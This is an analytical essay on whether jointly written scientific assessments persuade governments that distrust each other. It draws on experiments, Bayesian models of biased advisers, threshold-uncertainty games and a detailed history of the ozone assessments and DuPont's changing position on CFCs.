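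Mazzoleni and Zubani (2025), in *Evidence-Based Policymaking and Spatial Planning*, applied both lists to land-use planning in Lombardy, in northern Italy. They surveyed municipal policymakers and interviewed regional legislators and stakeholders. Whether decision makers found evidence usable depended most on its comprehensiveness and relevance, but also on the credibility of its source and the legitimacy of the planning process. Timing mattered more when the region wrote its planning rules than when municipalities drew up their plans.

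Political commitments consistently affected how the Lombard policymakers judged evidence. Mazzoleni and Zubani treat accountability to voters as a separate influence that neither list captures. This influence makes any rating of legitimacy harder to interpret. If a councillor who has promised to protect farmland rates a report opposing new housing as fair, her rating may mostly reflect her promise.

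Officials can also use evidence without basing their decisions on it. Mazzoleni and Zubani review a common distinction among three uses of research. Instrumental use directly informs a particular decision, conceptual use gradually changes how people think, and symbolic use serves to justify a decision already made, disarm opponents or gain time. *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) examined 22 cases of land and water management in Europe and Latin America. Participants did not report in any case that the research had served as an impartial arbiter between policy options, though most cases showed some conceptual learning.

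### A randomised experiment in Honduras

Interviews and case studies cannot easily separate the effect of legitimacy from the effects of other differences between audiences. Emmelhainz, Zarychta and colleagues (2021) partly addressed this problem with a randomised experiment in *Linking knowledge with action when engagement is out of reach*. They sent 261 public health workers and administrators in Honduras one of four versions of a letter about research on preventing teenage pregnancy. Every version recommended the same strategy, but the sender was either an official at the Ministry of Health or the health representative of the local mayor's office, and the letter presented the evidence either as statistics or as a story.

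The participants then rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the letter's salience, credibility and legitimacy, and how likely they were to use the information in their work. The table gives the average change in each rating.

| Change in the letter | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry official instead of mayor's office | +3.9 | +3.6 | +7.8 | +3.6 |
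| Statistics instead of a story | +4.7 | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Both changes together | +8.2 | +7.5 | +11.2 | +2.6 |

Having the ministry as the sender clearly raised legitimacy, but its effect on intention to act was about half as large and only weakly significant (p < 0.1). The result in the bottom row fits the framework less well. Statistics from the ministry significantly raised all three attributes compared with a story from the mayor's office, but the change in intention to act was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 8).

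The framework could still be correct despite this result. Participants' average intention to act was already 83 out of 100, with a median of 90, so many had little room to go higher. A sample of this size could also miss a modest effect. Emmelhainz and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, they conclude that salience, credibility and legitimacy jointly link the knowledge to the intention to act.

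A simple version of the calculation shows where the difficulty lies:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the letter's effect on an attribute such as legitimacy, and *b* is that attribute's effect on intention. Random assignment gives a good estimate of *a* but not of *b*, because participants' opinions of the letter were not randomly assigned. A nurse who already favoured the strategy might give everything high scores, which would make *b* look larger than it is. The ministry also runs the public health system, so some staff may have intended to follow the letter because it came from their employer, whether or not they thought the sender meant well.

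The outcome measured is also a stated intention, and Emmelhainz and colleagues call for future studies to measure behaviour. A person can say they will probably use a letter without giving anything up, whereas a state that keeps an emissions limit may have to close factories.

### Vague definitions and circular reasoning

The studies measure different things as legitimacy. For Clark and colleagues, it means that the process was fair and took account of the audience's concerns. In Honduras, the question was whether the sender aimed to improve adolescents' well-being, which is closer to goodwill than to fair procedure. The Lombardy study considered the legitimacy of the planning process, so its result may reflect the fairness of the decision more than the fairness of the evidence. Even if all of these studies had positive findings, together they would not strongly support any one claim.

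Heink and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, criticise the framework for vague definitions and overlapping attributes, and warn about circular reasoning. Researchers can fix the vague definitions fairly easily by specifying what counts as fair treatment in a given setting, such as whether a government could nominate authors and whether the authors answered its comments. Different settings may need different indicators, but each study can at least state its own in advance.

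Overlap between the attributes is a harder problem. Mazzoleni and Zubani found credibility and legitimacy to be interconnected, not distinct, and in Honduras a change of sender and presentation raised all three ratings together. Correlated attributes can still be different, as height and weight are, and these sometimes separate, as in a technically sound crop-breeding programme that excluded farmers. But if credibility and legitimacy usually rise together, researchers need a good number of these unusual cases to show that legitimacy has an effect of its own.

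The reasoning becomes circular when a researcher treats influence as a sign of legitimacy, and the same problem makes the threshold claim hard to refute. Clark and colleagues partly avoid it by treating the attributes as judgements that audiences make, which researchers can study separately from what those audiences later do.

To avoid it fully, a researcher would need to record those judgements before the outcome is known. Even then, governments may say what suits them. Specific complaints about procedure would therefore be better evidence than general praise or blame, if the government made them before it knew the findings.

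### Comparing whole regimes

Some political scientists compare many environmental regimes to see whether those with better shared knowledge of the problem work better. These comparisons come closer to measuring compliance than a survey of planners does. But the literature on regimes offers support for more than one view of science. Clark and colleagues cite a large comparison by Edward Miles and others (2002) both for the sceptical idea that powerful countries use information to manipulate weaker ones and for the idea that discussing the science can build trust and agreement that lead to changes in behaviour.

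A strong correlation between shared knowledge and a regime's success would not show whether legitimacy played a role. Governments can agree about a problem because each trusts its own scientists, without any joint report. Problems that are cheap to solve may also have both more scientific agreement and better compliance, since few firms have a reason to dispute the findings or break the rules.

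## Why might a jointly written report persuade parties that distrust one another?

Many scholars of international relations doubt that a jointly written report would persuade parties that distrust one another. Clark and colleagues cite realists such as Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz for the view that governments expect each other to spread information to manipulate them. A ministry that thinks this way will suspect a foreign assessment of serving foreign interests, especially when the problem affects its own security or economy.

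But a suspicious government can't safely ignore every warning either. If a danger is real, the country's welfare may depend on what other countries do about it, and Clark and colleagues note that governments may be more open to new information when they recognise this. Such a government needs a way to tell honest warnings from self-serving ones.

Joint authorship might help in four ways. Agreement between opponents may itself be evidence that the findings are right. Scientists who took part may present the findings in their own countries. A government that has had its say may find an unwelcome result easier to accept. A government that has taken part may also find it harder to deny the findings later.

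### Agreement between opponents

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the model to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Suppose a general has supported every proposed military operation. The president learns almost nothing if he recommends the next one, but she has good reason to expect a disaster if he advises against it.

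The same reasoning applies to a report with authors from opposing sides. Take an invented example, in which a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a widely used chemical is a serious danger. A rival country, whose firms sell a substitute, reports that it is. The government thinks the rival would report this with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious, and with probability 0.6 even if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is easiest to apply to odds:

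new odds = old odds × P(report | serious) / P(report | not serious)

The government's initial odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A report that a rival writes alone multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives odds of about 0.64 and a probability of about 0.39. This raises the government's belief by only nine percentage points, so the realists are nearly right about such a report.

Suppose a country that exports the chemical, and would lose from controls, must decide whether to endorse the report. The table shows what the government should believe, given the exporter's decision and how it usually behaves.

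| The exporter's response | Probability if serious | Probability if not serious | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses, and would rarely endorse a false alarm | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Endorses, but would sign almost anything | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Refuses, and would rarely endorse a false alarm | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The endorsement is persuasive mainly because the exporter would be unlikely to give it if the danger were minor (the 0.1 in the top row). An endorsement from an exporter that signs whatever its diplomats give it is very weak evidence, however much the exporter stands to lose.

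Organisers also take a risk when they ask an opponent to endorse a report. If the exporter refuses, the government ends up less worried than it was before it heard from anyone. With these numbers, the exporter endorses the report only about a third of the time.

A refusal is much less informative if it may have nothing to do with the science. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the exporter will refuse whatever the report contains, perhaps because it is quarrelling with the host government. The probability of a refusal is then 0.65 if the danger is serious and 0.95 if it is not. A refusal lowers the government's estimate of the probability that the danger is serious from 0.39 to about 0.31, rather than to 0.18 as it would if the decision depended only on the science. If the exporter always refuses for political reasons, the estimate stays at 0.39. How much other governments could learn about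 AI from the United States' refusal to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report therefore depended on its reason for refusing.

An endorsement is equally strong evidence of serious danger despite the quarrel. The quarrel halves the chance of an endorsement, from 0.7 to 0.35 if the danger is serious and from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is not, so an endorsement is still seven times as likely when the danger is serious. A reader can reasonably give a lot of weight to an opponent's signature and little to its absence.

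### When the experts are not independent

The calculation multiplies the two ratios, which is correct only if the rival and the exporter reach their verdicts independently, given the truth about the chemical. But the exporter's toxicologists may have trained in the rival's laboratories, or the same foundation may pay for both countries' research. Either would make the two countries likely to make the same mistake.

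Suppose there is a 50% chance that the exporter's experts follow the rival's report instead of judging for themselves. The probability that they endorse it rises to 0.85 if the danger is serious and to 0.55 if it is not. Their endorsement then raises belief that the danger is serious to only about 0.50, instead of 0.82. If the experts always follow the rival, their endorsement adds no information.

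Writing a report together makes its authors less independent. Authors who spend two years in the same meetings persuade each other, which may well improve the report, but their signatures no longer represent separate readings of the evidence. They can also bargain over the wording until everyone can sign, a particular risk where governments approve a summary line by line, as they do in the IPCC. If the text is bland enough, an exporting country would sign it almost regardless of the evidence, so its signature gives other parties little reason to trust the findings.

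Adding an adviser can also make another adviser less truthful. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult an ally, whose information may be redundant, and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. In some cases the leader does better to exclude the ally, because this keeps the better-informed adviser truthful. A panel with dozens of authors is a different setting, but the result gives organisers some reason not to assume that everyone will be equally candid whoever else takes part.

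### Evidence that opponents bring out

Besides deciding whether to sign, each opponent has a reason to produce the evidence that the other would leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study a decision maker who receives verifiable information from people who want to influence the decision. Lawyers in a trial are roughly in this position, since they can choose which documents to show the judge but cannot safely forge them.

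Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition between them. She can be suspicious of what a party leaves out. If a chemical company publishes tests on skin irritation but none on cancer, she can guess that the cancer results would be unfavorable. When the decision maker is less expert, competition does not generally bring out all the relevant information, though it can bring out much of it if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

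This suggests that joint reports should matter most to governments with few scientists of their own, but only if the authors have opposing interests. A panel from countries that all want controls would give these governments much less protection against bias. Some ozone panels included experts from the industries that made or used the chemicals, whose interests often differed from those of campaigners and regulators.

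Alexander Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), makes a similar point about the UN Security Council. He asks why a powerful state that could use force alone would first seek the Council's approval. Outsiders learn little from the approval of a coalition of like-minded allies, who joined because they agreed. They learn more from the Council's approval because its fifteen members have much more varied interests. Thompson borrows this idea from research on committees in the US Congress. According to that research, a committee is most informative when its members are diverse and its middle member is close to the middle of the whole chamber.

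Readers may also have good reason to trust people who share their leanings. *Audi Alteram Partem*, an experiment on how people choose between sources, starts from a model of two sources with opposite biases. Each reports the truth when it knows it and otherwise reports whatever it prefers. In this model, a Bayesian reader should usually consult the source that leans towards what she already believes, unless the other is sufficiently more reliable.

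In one model, a government that doubts a danger can ask either a sceptical scientist or an alarmed one. The sceptic will call the danger real only if he knows it is, whereas the alarmed scientist will call it real even when he does not know. A joint report can include the sceptic as an author, and if he signs it, the government gets the warning from the person it would have asked anyway.

Actual readers may not weigh sources so carefully. Zhang and Rand gave US Democrats and Republicans incentives to judge correctly whether nonpolitical news headlines were accurate. Accurate information swayed Democrats less when it came from Republicans than from fellow Democrats. Republicans showed no such bias. Governments have professional analysts and much more at stake, but people who discount an opponent even on nonpolitical questions may also discount an opponent's half of a joint report.

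### Scientists who carry the findings home

A minister may not need to trust a rival country's scientists if her own scientists worked alongside them. The political scientist Peter Haas studied what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of specialists who work in different countries but agree on a problem's causes and on what would help. According to Clark and colleagues' summary of this research, policymakers facing a complex problem often seek out experts with links to these networks, because those experts can better explain how serious the problem is and what the options are.

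Joint authorship can create or strengthen these links. An author who has seen the raw data, and watched colleagues from other countries fail to explain it away, can tell her government things that the published text does not, such as which objections the panel considered and which figures she still doubts. The realist objection has less force here because the minister hears this from someone the government chose.

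A joint report can persuade a government through its own experts only if the government listens to them. Experts who spend years working with foreign colleagues may come to seem less like the government's own people, especially if they return with bad news. Some governments also have few specialists to send.

Negotiators may also fail to absorb good information when they receive it. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied 217 policymakers at COP21, the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The researchers first asked how likely it was that the world would warm by less than 2°C by 2100, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C. The median estimate of the chance of staying below 2°C was only 8%.

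Each participant then saw the major climate models' forecasts for an emissions path based on countries' pledges. The researchers asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that emissions followed that path. About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, another 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. Overall, the policymakers stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the forecasts.

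Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with 140 European MBA students who had trained to play countries in a simulated climate negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved further toward the forecasts, and a quarter of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly. Among the policymakers, active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the others did.

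The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Policymakers were more confident in their original answers than students were. Negotiators may also have avoided answers that differed from their country's official position. Finally, some participants may have answered a different question by considering how likely the emissions path was instead of taking it as given.

Confidence does not easily explain why the negotiators moved least. They were about as confident as the other policymakers, and the more confident negotiators were no further from the forecasts than the less confident ones. Loyalty to an official position fits this pattern better, though the experiment did not test it directly. If loyalty is the reason, persuading a negotiator may achieve little until her instructions change, and a scientist who reports to the ministry at home may be better placed to change them than one who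 briefs the delegation. However, if participants were answering a different question, their answers would provide little evidence about resistance to science.

The researchers also tested different ways of presenting the forecasts by randomly assigning each participant to one of three charts. All three showed the average forecast and the range that covered 90% of the models, but one added a dot for every model's estimate. Policymakers who saw the dots were more likely to move their own estimates close to the forecasts, although policymakers rated the three charts as equally credible. The choice of chart made no significant difference for the students.

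One plausible reason is that the dots let policymakers see how far separate models agreed, instead of taking a summary on trust. A joint report might do the same if it showed each national team's estimate beside the common one. But the experiment did not vary who had made the forecasts, so we cannot tell from it whether policymakers would respond more to a jointly written report than to one from a single country.

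### Having had a say

The mechanisms described so far persuade people by giving them better evidence that a joint report's findings are true. A government might also accept an unwelcome finding because the authors listened to its objections and answered them, even if it still thinks they got some things wrong. Of the four mechanisms, this one depends most directly on legitimacy. The inshore fishermen of Newfoundland, for example, might have accepted a lower estimate of the cod stock more readily if government scientists had found a way to include their catches.

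It is hard to find cases in which being heard had an effect of its own. A government that asks for a change and gets it may like the report better simply because the text now suits its interests. Stronger evidence would come from a government that argued for a change, received a reasoned refusal, and accepted the finding anyway, provided the reasons themselves had not convinced it.

Fair treatment of a delegate may not sway the people who make the decision. The official who attended the meetings may feel that the authors treated her with respect, but the finance minister, who was not there, may care only about the cost of the controls. Consultation can also make things worse if it raises expectations that it doesn't meet. A government that submits two hundred comments and sees no sign that anyone read them has a new complaint about the process.

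Thompson compares the two kinds of explanation in his study of the 1990–91 Gulf War, when the United States sought the Security Council's approval before using force against Iraq. He concludes that the information the Council's involvement gave to other governments and their citizens explains the case better than legitimacy does. A single case about war is weak evidence about scientific assessments, but it does show that a body with varied members can win support for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone feels fairly treated.

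### Making denial costly

A government that nominated authors, commented on the drafts and welcomed the finished report will find it awkward to claim later that the science is a foreign deception, because other governments and its own opposition can quote its earlier statement. The embarrassment may be small, but it could be enough to discourage a government that only weakly wants to reject the findings.

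This works only if the government itself has endorsed something specific. When experts serve in a personal capacity, as the members of the UN's AI panel do, their governments can more easily disown what they write. A new administration may also feel no embarrassment about contradicting the old one, and may even welcome the chance.

If governments expect to be harmed by later denying a report they endorsed, they will be more careful about what they endorse. Some will refuse to sign or will insist on weaker wording, which makes agreement harder to reach. But an endorsement that is hard to take back is better evidence for everyone else, because the government that gave it is less likely to be one that signs almost anything.

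Even when denying the findings would harm its interests, a government that wants to avoid controls can accept them all, promise to act and then do less than it promised. Experiments in which people make public pledges before deciding how much to pay give some idea of when this happens.

### Shared knowledge of an uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten to play a game about avoiding a shared catastrophe. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for a common pool, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but they were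 not binding.

In one version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In a second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in a fourth, both were uncertain. After the players bought their chips, they watched a computerised wheel spin to set any uncertain amount. Ten groups played each version.

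When the players knew the threshold, 18 of the 20 groups reached it, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be, but none of the 20 groups reached it when the threshold was unknown. The average contribution fell from about 151 chips in the first version to 77 in the third, although the average proposal rose from 152 to 166. Players were using their proposals partly to encourage others to contribute.

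Incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the last player can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays €0.05, so she would spend €1 on an expensive chip to gain €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all be better off if everyone bought more, but each has a reason to leave it to the others.

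In general, a player who cares only about her own money will help the group reach complete safety only if

*R* ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*)

where *R* is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, *X* the loss from missing it, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* what each chip pays her. With a loss of €15, the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the line.

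| Possible threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 paper's results, so the three ranges between them are the new evidence. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that did not reach complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. A slightly wider range made every group fail.

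The players had no reason to distrust the science, because everyone in a group received the same accurate description of the danger. Real assessments are unlikely to achieve that much agreement. If cooperation can fail even then, a report that every government believes may still change very little. The last column also suggests that a public promise does not bind people much when they would gain by breaking it. In the 2012 experiment, players trusted each other more when they knew the threshold, because they could see that the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy.

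Students who play once and anonymously have little reputation to lose, whereas governments meet every year. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. Some groups knew that they needed to contribute $120 in total. The rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

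If the threshold had been $120, 90% of the groups that knew it from the start would have avoided catastrophe, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 made little difference: 40% of the groups that received it would have avoided catastrophe. With a warning that narrowed the range to $108–132, the share was 70%, and the warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. With ten groups in each version, though, the difference between 70% and 30% is not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning gave the $132 ($22 per player) that would have guaranteed their safety.

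Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. A joint report that persuades governments that a dangerous threshold exists may therefore encourage some cooperation, even if nobody knows where the threshold is.

The exact width at which cooperation collapsed is unlikely to carry over to real negotiations, because it depends on the costs and the potential loss. If each player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game stood to lose €100, the same formula would put that width at about 105 chips, and even the 100–200 range would be narrow enough for cooperation. The prospect of a much worse catastrophe could therefore sustain cooperation despite a good deal of uncertainty about where the catastrophe begins.

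A report that narrows the range of possible thresholds enough could in theory make a treaty largely self-enforcing because, as Barrett argued in earlier theoretical work, the catastrophe itself is then the penalty for doing too little. For the climate, however, Barrett and Dannenberg think that much of the uncertainty about thresholds cannot be reduced. They recommend that negotiators look for other ways to change the incentives, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it.

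## Did the ozone assessments lead states and firms to accept controls?

The ozone assessments probably led the largest CFC producer, and then several governments, to accept tighter controls sooner than they otherwise would have. They did less to produce the original 1987 treaty. The big chemical companies also stood to make money from controls throughout this period, so separating the assessments' influence from the profit motive depends largely on the exact dates and on what each company and government knew at the time.

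### Estimates that would not settle

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. By then DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and meanwhile asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science.

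Consumers turned away from CFC sprays before regulators acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFC propellants, and other brands followed. US regulators banned CFC propellants in spray cans in March 1978, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records in its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). European governments rejected this approach, and European firms kept selling CFCs for sprays.

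The scientific estimates then changed repeatedly. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16% loss of ozone, and in 1980 the EPA proposed to extend controls beyond sprays. In 1982 and 1983 the academy lowered its estimate to 2–4%. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues describe a 1981 assessment, sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and US agencies, that estimated a loss of up to about 15% by the middle of the 21st century if emissions stayed at their 1974 level. A government could cite an official estimate to support almost any policy it preferred. As the academy's estimates fell, pressure for regulation faded and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

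Nobody had a reliable estimate of how far industry could cut CFC use. The policy scholar Edward Parson describes two 1979 estimates in his *Issues in Science and Technology* article, *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could reduce its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and an academy committee put the maximum at 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to contradict the companies.

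Governments nevertheless signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, on 22 March 1985. In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, Pielke points out that British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole later that year, and he uses the dates to argue that scientific consensus did not drive the policy. He seems right about the Convention, but it required no cuts, so governments could sign it without deciding which estimate to believe.

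### The joint assessment and the 1987 treaty

WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume international assessment, replaced the competing estimates. Its sponsors included NASA, UNEP, the European Commission and a West German research body, so it was not simply an American report.

The joint assessment's effect is easiest to trace inside DuPont. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of the company's CFC division, and Mac McFarland, a company atmospheric scientist, began their own evaluation. They used models and assumptions similar to the assessment's and took account of the industry's rising production. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986, just after the industry's lobby group had done the same.

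Several other things had changed by then. The ozone hole had opened where no model had predicted one. Scientists still disagreed about the cause, but the hole frightened people more than a gradual decline had. Steed and the lobby group's director expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted first. CFCs had also become a poor business. Their prices, adjusted for inflation, had not risen in more than a decade, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much.

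European producers could read the same assessment, and Maxwell and Briscoe think these producers shared DuPont's long-term economic interests. But the producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and they accepted only limits that left room for growth. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that they were still citing scientific uncertainty after the American firms had changed position. The European Commission's sponsorship of the science evidently did not persuade them.

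The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs, a compromise that matched no scientific estimate of what the ozone layer needed. EPA officials had said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. DuPont maintained that the science justified a limit on production but no immediate reduction. It supported the treaty anyway, because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law that would not bind its European rivals. This suggests that politics and competition influenced DuPont's decision more than the assessment did.

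### Three weeks in March 1988

The evidence became much stronger soon after the signing. Aircraft flying over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which tied the hole to chlorine. Meanwhile, the more than 100 scientists on the Ozone Trends Panel were re-evaluating the ground and satellite records to check whether ozone had declined worldwide. NASA had formed the panel in October 1986 with WMO, UNEP and two other American agencies. In mid-March 1988 the panel announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter.

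Only days earlier, DuPont had rejected in writing a February request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper critical of the company, quotes chairman Richard Heckert's 4 March reply that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production completely. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone issue, also puts three weeks between the refusal and the reversal.

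The timing of DuPont's decision is hard to explain without the panel's findings, because substitutes did not become cheaper in those three weeks and CFCs did not become less profitable. DuPont also had no finished replacement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the company said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. It had recently abandoned a promising solvent that poisoned laboratory animals, and if its new refrigerant failed the same tests, a competitor might take the lead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

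McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Steed told the head of their division at the company that production would have to nearly stop for the stratosphere to recover. Senior managers accepted this within a week.

Maxwell and Briscoe give the panel less credit. In their view, DuPont had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, and in 1988 it only sped up the transition. Managers also understood that the findings would bring regulation sooner, and the head of external affairs argued that competitors would announce a withdrawal first if DuPont hesitated. One DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, which may be true, but managers had already had two years to work them out.

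The episode is good evidence that the panel's findings affected when DuPont acted, but it does not show whether the company's managers were convinced or were anticipating what Congress and the EPA would do. A company that expects regulators to believe a report has a reason to act on it even if its own managers have doubts.

Scholars also disagree about what the panel established. Grundmann, citing the political scientist Karen Litfin, says its members agreed that ozone had declined but not on the cause. Maxwell and Briscoe treat the findings as further confirmation that chlorine was responsible. If Grundmann is right, DuPont and others acted before the scientists had agreed on what caused the global decline, although data from the Antarctic flights had by then largely explained the ozone hole.

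Other audiences reacted at different speeds. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that makers of plastic foam food packaging agreed in April 1988 to stop using CFCs, helped by a less harmful substitute that DuPont and Allied had just put on sale. In August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* described a worried industry representative who hoped governments would keep the 50% target. The head of the EPA did not call for going beyond the treaty until September, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that he cited the Ozone Trends Panel.

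The twelve members of the European Community agreed to eliminate CFCs in March 1989. Britain, one of the more reluctant members, had by then received two reports from its own ozone scientists, so it is hard to tell whether the international or the national science did more to persuade it.

### How the treaty turns findings into limits

The regular reviews under Article 6 matter much more because Article 2 lets the parties adjust limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without a new treaty. The parties try to reach consensus on each adjustment. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. The new limit needs no ratification and binds every party, including any that voted against it, usually six months after formal notice. To control a new chemical, the parties must adopt an amendment,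 which binds only the states that ratify it.

At London in 1990, the parties agreed to cut the five original CFCs to zero by adjustment and brought carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform under control by amendment. The adjustment, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, also committed them to meet again in 1992 to try to speed up the schedule.

| Assessment | Meeting that followed | Limit on the five CFCs in developed countries |
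|---|---|---|
| *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 |
| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988, and expert panels, 1989 | London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| WMO–UNEP assessment, 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

DuPont changed its position again in 1991. In January 1990 it had told Congress that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects failed industry predictions. In October 1991 WMO and UNEP reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. DuPont responded by bringing its own deadline forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons, the related gases used in fire extinguishers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). This reversal is weaker evidence of the assessments' influence than the one in 1988, because DuPont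 had spent the twenty-one months since that warning developing substitutes.

A new assessment did not always lead to an amendment. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994) ends its chronology of reports and treaty changes with a "Vienna Amendment" in 1995, followed by a question mark. The parties met in Vienna that year and adjusted some limits but adopted no amendment.

The legal texts give the assessments a formal role. In the *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997), the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened controls on other chemicals and declared that they were acting on the basis of the Article 6 assessments. This wording is formulaic and is weak evidence of what persuaded the delegates. The adjustment procedure also makes a government's motives harder to infer, since a state that does nothing ends up with a tighter obligation whether or not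 it believes the science. Still, a state that strongly objected could have fought the consensus or left the treaty.

### Who sits on the panels

UNEP began organising the expert panels in 1988, and the parties approved them the following year. UNEP's *Assessment Panels* records that technology and economics at first had separate panels. These merged in 1990. Although the parties formally control the panels' membership, Parson says that the organisers assembled the first panels so hastily that the panels could choose their own participants and write their reports with little political oversight. He thinks this independence made them much more effective.

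The scientific panel covers the state of the ozone layer and atmospheric chemistry. For its 1994 report, 230 scientists wrote and 147 reviewed, from 36 countries in all. After a round of anonymous comments by mail, 80 participants met in Switzerland to settle the final changes, and they wrote the executive summary themselves. The environmental panel assesses the damage that ozone loss would do. Most of its members specialize in how ultraviolet light affects living things and chemical reactions.

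The panels also worked out the consequences of particular policies. One scenario in the draft that UNEP (1989) prepared for the parties was a phase-out of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, with 20% of the CFCs replaced by HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone. Delegates could therefore look up the rough effects of an option they were about to negotiate, which made the report far more salient than a general warning.

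### The technology panel

The technology panel faced the same problem that Rand and the academy had failed to solve. The people who knew whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs worked for companies that used CFCs, and companies generally don't like to help regulators restrict what they do.

The panel's organisers set up separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and recruited mostly from companies that used the chemicals. At first they excluded employees of the companies that made CFCs, because negotiators mistrusted those firms after their long resistance to controls. The producers were allowed in after the panel finished its first assessment.

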